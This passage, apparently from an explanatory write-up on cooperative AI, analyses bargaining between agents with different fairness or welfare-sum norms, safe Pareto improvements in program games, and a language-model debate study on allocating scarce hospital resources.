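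An agent does better by accepting either criterion if its partner is likely enough to insist on one. Let p be the probability that the second agent accepts only fairness, and assume it otherwise accepts either criterion. The first agent expects 4(1 − p) if it insists on the sum and 2p + 3(1 − p) if it is flexible, so flexibility is better when p is above 1/3. The same threshold applies to the second agent. If each agent insists on its preferred criterion a third of the time, neither can gain by changing how often it insists, and one meeting in nine fails.

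In the draft's table for the concert game, the first agent's payoff falls from 4 to 3 if it adds fairness to its list when the second agent is already flexible. This contradicts the claim by Stastny and colleagues that an agent never leaves either side worse off by accepting additional criteria, though the claim holds in this game when the partner accepts only one criterion. In a pure coordination game, flexibility doesn't lower either agent's payoff because each agent values both outcomes equally.

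Better communication would not remove the trade-off. Suppose the first agent follows the sum norm and the second follows the fairness norm, and neither can be exploited, so a partner of either does best by following that agent's norm. The first agent then gets at most 2, its payoff under the fairness norm, and the second gets at most 1, its payoff under the sum norm. Together they get at most 3, compared with 4 or 5 under a shared norm. An agent that helps a mismatched pair do better must be exploitable by some partner.

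### Limits and a possible safety net

Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have a correct model of the game and know each other's rewards. Real companies, however, may train agents in different simulators and have reasons to misreport what they want. The adaptive agents also rely on a short list of criteria and a fixed rule for switching between them. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use, and note that agents may also disagree about facts.

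The simplest remedy is for the designers to agree on a criterion before training. According to the draft, this is easy in toy games but probably too difficult to do fully for complex systems. Even designers who accept both criteria may disagree about how often to use each one, which is another bargaining problem.

A more modest aim is to reduce the losses when bargaining fails. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default plan, but if the two plans would lead to an inefficient outcome and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it. They show that, under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it could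 receive in any efficient outcome.

In the concert game, these payoffs are 2 for the first agent and 1 for the second, the same as the limits for mismatched agents that can't be exploited. The programs could average these payoffs by spending a third of the time each on choosing Bach together, choosing Stravinsky together and choosing different concerts. An agent gives up no bargaining advantage by accepting this safety net, since every efficient agreement would give it at least as much. But the result requires programs that can read each other's code exactly, and it does not determine which norm they should follow.

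### Language models with an assigned principle

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) come closer to the original problem in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, which uses language models, but they assigned a principle to only one agent in each pair. In 600 debates, two agents proposed ways to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent received documents on one of six ethical principles. Its partner had either no assigned principle or instructions to favour certain demographic groups.

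When their partner had no assigned principle, agents given Rawls's principle met an average of 67% of the worst-served patient's needs in their final proposals, compared with 50% for agents given utilitarianism. They scored lower on expected survival, at 4.94 compared with 5.17. The assigned principles therefore moved the results in the expected directions. But agents told to give extra weight to disadvantaged patients did better than both groups on both measures, at 74% and 5.54.

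Debating a Rawlsian agent did not persuade the unassigned agents to adopt maximin. After three rounds, their own final proposals met 37% of the worst-served patient's needs, compared with 42% after debating a utilitarian agent.
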